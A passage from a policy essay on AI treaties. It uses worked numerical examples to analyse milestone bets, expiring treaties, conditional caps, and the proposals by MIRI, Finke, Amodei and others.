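If two governments' forecasts still differ after they have seen the same evidence, the governments can make the terms of a deal depend on whose forecast proves right. In the earlier example, the leader put the chance of decisive AI within ten years at 0.8, the follower put it at 0.2, and no fixed split of 100 units satisfied both.

Suppose the two states choose an observable milestone to stand for decisive AI. The leader gets 85 units if AI reaches the milestone within ten years and 40 if it does not, and the follower gets the rest.

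| | Share if AI reaches the milestone | Share if it does not | Value by the state's own estimate | Least it will accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 85 | 40 | 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 40 = 76 | 72 |
| Follower | 15 | 60 | 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 60 = 51 | 32 |

Both states sign. The two values add up to 127, although there are only 100 units to share, because each state expects to win the bet. A much smaller bet would also work. If the leader got 74 units if the milestone was reached and 66 otherwise, the leader would value the deal at 72.4 and the follower at 32.4.

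The larger bet is safer for both states because its outcomes resemble those of a race. After subtracting the 10 units each state loses by racing, the leader would finish a race with 80 units if decisive AI arrived and 40 if it didn't. The follower would finish with 0 or 40. The larger bet gives each state at least as much in either case, so both could sign without estimating the probability of decisive AI. Under the smaller bet, a leader that reached the milestone would have 74 units and might wish it had raced for 80.

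### Contingent contracts

Negotiation specialists call this kind of deal a contingent contract. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen* gives the example of a builder who promises to finish a room in two months and a customer who doubts it. The customer can offer a 5 percent bonus for finishing on time and demand a 5 percent penalty for finishing late, terms that a builder who meant the promise should be happy to accept.

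O'Reilly's *Truth 32. Contingent agreements* recommends contingent agreements when negotiators have no relevant data or disagree about how to interpret it. Two governments with different prior beliefs about AI timelines are in that position.

The Harvard Program on Negotiation warns that one side may know more than the other. For example, a customer could pay a bonus to a builder who knew all along that the job was easy. A state that leads in AI and has unreleased models has this kind of advantage, but a well-designed agreement can still protect the state that is behind.

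In the earlier example where only the leader knew whether the chance was 0.8 or 0.2, the follower's best fixed offer failed 40 percent of the time. If the follower offered the bet instead, the leader would accept in either case, because the bet is worth more to it than racing (76 compared with 72 if the chance is 0.8, and 49 compared with 48 if it is 0.2). The follower's estimate of the chance was 0.44, so it would expect 0.44 × 15 + 0.56 × 60 = 40.2 units from the bet, compared with 34.4 from its best fixed offer.

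The bet also makes exaggeration less useful. A leader who believes the chance is 0.8 values the bet at 76 units and prefers it to a fixed 72, while a leader who believes the chance is only 0.2 prefers the fixed 72.

### Treaties that expire

States can also allow for an uncertain future by giving a treaty an end date. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) draws on a random sample of 234 international agreements concluded between 1925 and 2004. States designed most of them to be temporary. About 60 percent of the agreements dealt with matters where events could greatly change who gained, or where nobody knew how the agreement would work in practice. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) found that states use fixed terms more often when uncertainty is high and when they dislike risk, and less often when a fixed term is burdensome.

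The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 shows how an end date can settle a dispute about the future. It set export quotas to raise the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African states expected their own production to grow and wanted flexibility. They agreed on quotas for a limited time, then changed them in 1968, 1976 and 1983. By the 1983 agreement, Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. Koremenos argues that without the end date, the states could not have resolved their dispute over quotas.

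A five-year AI treaty could likewise help governments that disagree about how advanced AI will be in 2040. It would help less if one of them expected AI to give some state a decisive advantage within the five years, because a state that had fallen permanently behind would have little to bargain with in the next round of negotiations.

Governments might also learn little from a first treaty. Koremenos's 2001 study *Loosening the ties that bind* finds that renegotiation is less valuable when outcomes depend heavily on things other than the agreement. If AI progress slowed under a cap, a worried government could credit the cap, while a sceptical one could say that progress would have slowed anyway.

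### Limits that wait for a milestone

Limits can also begin when AI reaches a milestone. Suppose a cap on training makes each government lose 10 units of value but spares it a loss of 30 if dangerous AI would otherwise arrive. Suppose also that AI reaches the milestone only if the danger is real, and does so early enough for the cap to prevent it.

| Government | Its estimate of the danger | Value of a cap from the start | Value of a cap that waits for the milestone |
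|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 80% | 0.8 × 30 − 10 = 14 | 0.8 × (30 − 10) = 16 |
| Sceptical | 20% | 0.2 × 30 − 10 = −4 | 0.2 × (30 − 10) = 4 |

The sceptical government refuses an immediate cap but accepts one that takes effect only when AI reaches a milestone, because it expects that never to happen. The worried government also prefers the delayed cap, since it sees some chance that a cap will prove unnecessary. A government that doubts whether AI has any decisive threshold could still sign, provided both sides could observe the milestone.

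AI companies have made if-then commitments, which set out what a developer will do if its AI gains a dangerous ability. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2025. Finke's proposal and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the American nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would both impose limits first and relax them as milestones are reached. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period for each major new model.

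| Design | Trigger | Who judges it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitments | A model gains an ability that its developer has named as dangerous | The developer | Stronger safeguards, or a halt until they are ready |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Training passes a computing threshold, and audits then find an unacceptable risk | A network of national AI safety institutes | Audits at the threshold, then a pause |
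| Finke's treaty | The world meets agreed conditions for developing AI safely | A new organisation, using conditions the signatories accept | The cap on training compute rises |
| MIRI's draft | Safety research and controls on misuse become good enough | The United States and China, each with a veto | The halt ends |
| Amodei's waiting period | A developer trains a significantly more capable model | The developer, in Anthropic's voluntary version | A wait before the model helps to build the next one |

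Holden Karnofsky gives an example of the first design in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that consumers could not easily get that help. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to define what level of risk is intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Companies with very different timelines could all make this promise, because a company that expects no such model would not expect the promise to burden it. But each company judges its own models and can rewrite its commitments.

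The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would give that judgement to governments. Training above the threshold would require audits of the model and of the developer's security and management, and the safety institutes could pause development. A sceptical government might sign, expecting the audits to create paperwork but not lead to a pause. But two institutes with different priors could read the same audit and disagree about whether to pause.

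Finke's treaty lasts five years, during which the new organisation proposes conditions for raising the cap. These must address uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the signatories cannot agree on the conditions in time, they may extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Finke assumes that the signatories hold similar beliefs about AI's economic benefits but expects some to fear its risks more than others, so the treaty requires them to approve the conditions jointly. Such a treaty has little precedent, because none of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed set out specific conditions for ending it.

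MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Its suggested conditions for lifting the halt include years of solved problems in AI safety and a consensus that the field's methods work on superintelligence. Pauses with conditions like these could last decades.

Under Finke's treaty, the cap ends unless governments agree to keep it, so a sceptical government can wait for it to expire. Under MIRI's draft, the limits stay unless both the United States and China agree to change them, so the more worried of the two can keep the halt in force. A government with a long timeline would therefore find Finke's treaty much easier to sign.

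Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a waiting period under American law, not a treaty, to slow a cycle in which each model quickly improves the next. It rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that he recommends waiting 60 to 90 days but that Anthropic will begin with 14. Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) says the company can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, and that Amodei also wants capability thresholds that would block a model unless its developer had made matching gains in safety.

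The waiting period would apply to each major model, so governments could adopt it without forecasting when AGI will arrive. But a country that adopted it alone could fall behind other countries. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models they could copy or steal would be less capable. They suggest starting with domestic rules and then aiming for international ones.

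### Hidden milestones

A developer that would have to stop on reaching a milestone has a reason to hide that it has done so, or to stop just short and continue by another route. Finke expects similar trouble when a milestone lifts limits. Companies with money at stake would try to meet the condition regardless of its purpose, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause AI accidents to prevent their removal.

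The best way to discourage a state from hiding evidence that AI has reached a milestone is to reward it for revealing that evidence. In the bet between the leader and the follower, the leader receives 45 more units if it can prove that AI has reached the milestone. If the same milestone triggered limits, the leader would hide it only if continuing in secret were worth more than those 45 units.

That reward would tempt the leader to claim success too early, so the two states would still need a judge they both trusted. Evaluators working inside AI companies could do part of this job. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and a treaty could let each government approve some of them.

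Governments could also choose a milestone that is hard to fake. Breakout time in the Iran agreement had this advantage, because inspectors could count the centrifuges. But Finke finds that for AI, conditions that are easy to verify are generally worse indicators of the danger. For example, everyone can tell when five years have passed, but not whether AI has become safe by then.

### A pact that stops the test

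A successful cap could prevent AI from ever reaching the milestone, and the follower would then win the bet even if its forecast had been wrong. Suppose the leader thinks signing would cut the chance of decisive AI within ten years from 0.8 to 0.1. It would then value the bet at 0.1 × 85 + 0.9 × 40 = 44.5, far below the 72 it wants.

The two states could avoid this by betting on something the cap leaves possible, such as whether AI trained within the cap could run a month-long software project unaided. With the same payments, the leader would sign if it put the chance at 72 percent or more, and the follower would sign if it put the chance at 62 percent or less.

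A treaty that caps only computing power would still let states test their predictions by watching AI's progress, which Finke expects to continue through better data and algorithms. MIRI's draft would make this much harder because it also restricts the research behind those improvements. The more completely a treaty stops progress, the harder it is for its signatories to settle their disagreement this way.

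### Measures that go out of date

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the number of operations required falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in about two years. A single invention can reduce the requirement faster than this trend. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, reduced it by an estimated factor of 7.2.

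Definitions can also be too vague to enforce. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks what would count as AI improving itself. A developer might use an AI agent to tidy up its training software, or let the agent run experiments and select the best results. Lorica is not sure what a ban on self-improvement would prohibit without a clear and enforceable definition.

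Governments can agree on a way to update the measure. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change the computing thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This allows a quick response to a sudden invention, but it also regularly gives the two governments a chance to reopen their dispute. They could make this less frequent by writing the expected change into the treaty, for instance by cutting the thresholds to a third of their previous level each year unless both agreed to stop.

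### Making the loser pay

Decisive AI would, by definition, make its owner very hard to punish, so a leading state that had it could ignore the treaty and keep all 100 units. Even before any state has decisive AI, states may resist terms that bind them tightly. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to grow stronger gives something up when it accepts terms that make an agreement hard to leave.

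The bet can reduce this problem because most of it goes to the leader when the leader is strong. The leader could receive 40 units and the follower 15 at signing, the smallest shares each can end up with. Only the remaining 45 would depend on the milestone. If AI reached it, the leader would receive them, so nobody would have to force a dominant state to give them up. If AI did not reach it, the leader would owe them to the follower but would not be dominant.

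A leader that expected to lose might still try to withdraw first. Finke's treaty would let a state leave with four months' notice after an extraordinary event, a period based on the shortest time yet taken to build a large AI data centre. To guard against early withdrawal, the two states could place the 45 units with a third party, perhaps as money or as computing equipment in a neutral country.

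A state can hand over chips, money or access to markets in advance, but it cannot hand over future restraint. If the treaty requires the leader to stop training once AI reaches the milestone, the follower must still trust it to stop. A leader that already has decisive AI could also take back whatever it handed over. The follower would have more power to respond to a breach if the milestone came well before decisive AI.

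### Triggers that come too late

Researchers at MIRI considered waiting for clearer signs of danger but rejected the idea because nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous. They also want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because after that governments would have to control every copy in use as well as new training. Their draft agreement therefore treats anyone who breaks its limits as trying to build superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI able to destroy humanity, so waiting for proof would defeat the agreement's purpose.

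In the example of the cap that takes effect at a milestone, suppose the milestone comes too late half the time, so that the cap still brings a loss of 10 units but prevents nothing. The worried government now values the delayed cap at 0.8 × (0.5 × 30 − 10) = 4, down from 16. It would much prefer an immediate cap, which it values at 14, but the sceptical government refuses that. Both governments still do better with the unreliable trigger than with no deal.

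A trigger can also be reached in time but require too weak a response. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposal in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to driving near a cliff in thick fog and slowing down slightly instead of stopping. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen its wait, according to BNN Bloomberg.

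The best answer is to set an earlier trigger. Developers can also act when they cannot rule out that a model is dangerous, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before determining whether the model had crossed its threshold for helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Governments can also prepare the response in advance. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called on AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their own successors.

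But an early trigger will sometimes impose limits when there is no danger, which the sceptical government wanted to avoid. It expects the cap to save it 0.2 × 30 = 6 units on average. It will sign if it thinks an early milestone has a 40 percent chance of triggering the cap, because it then expects to lose 4 units, but it will refuse at 70 percent, when it expects to lose 7. The worried government can therefore move the trigger earlier only as long as the sceptical government puts the chance of the limits taking effect at 60 percent or less.
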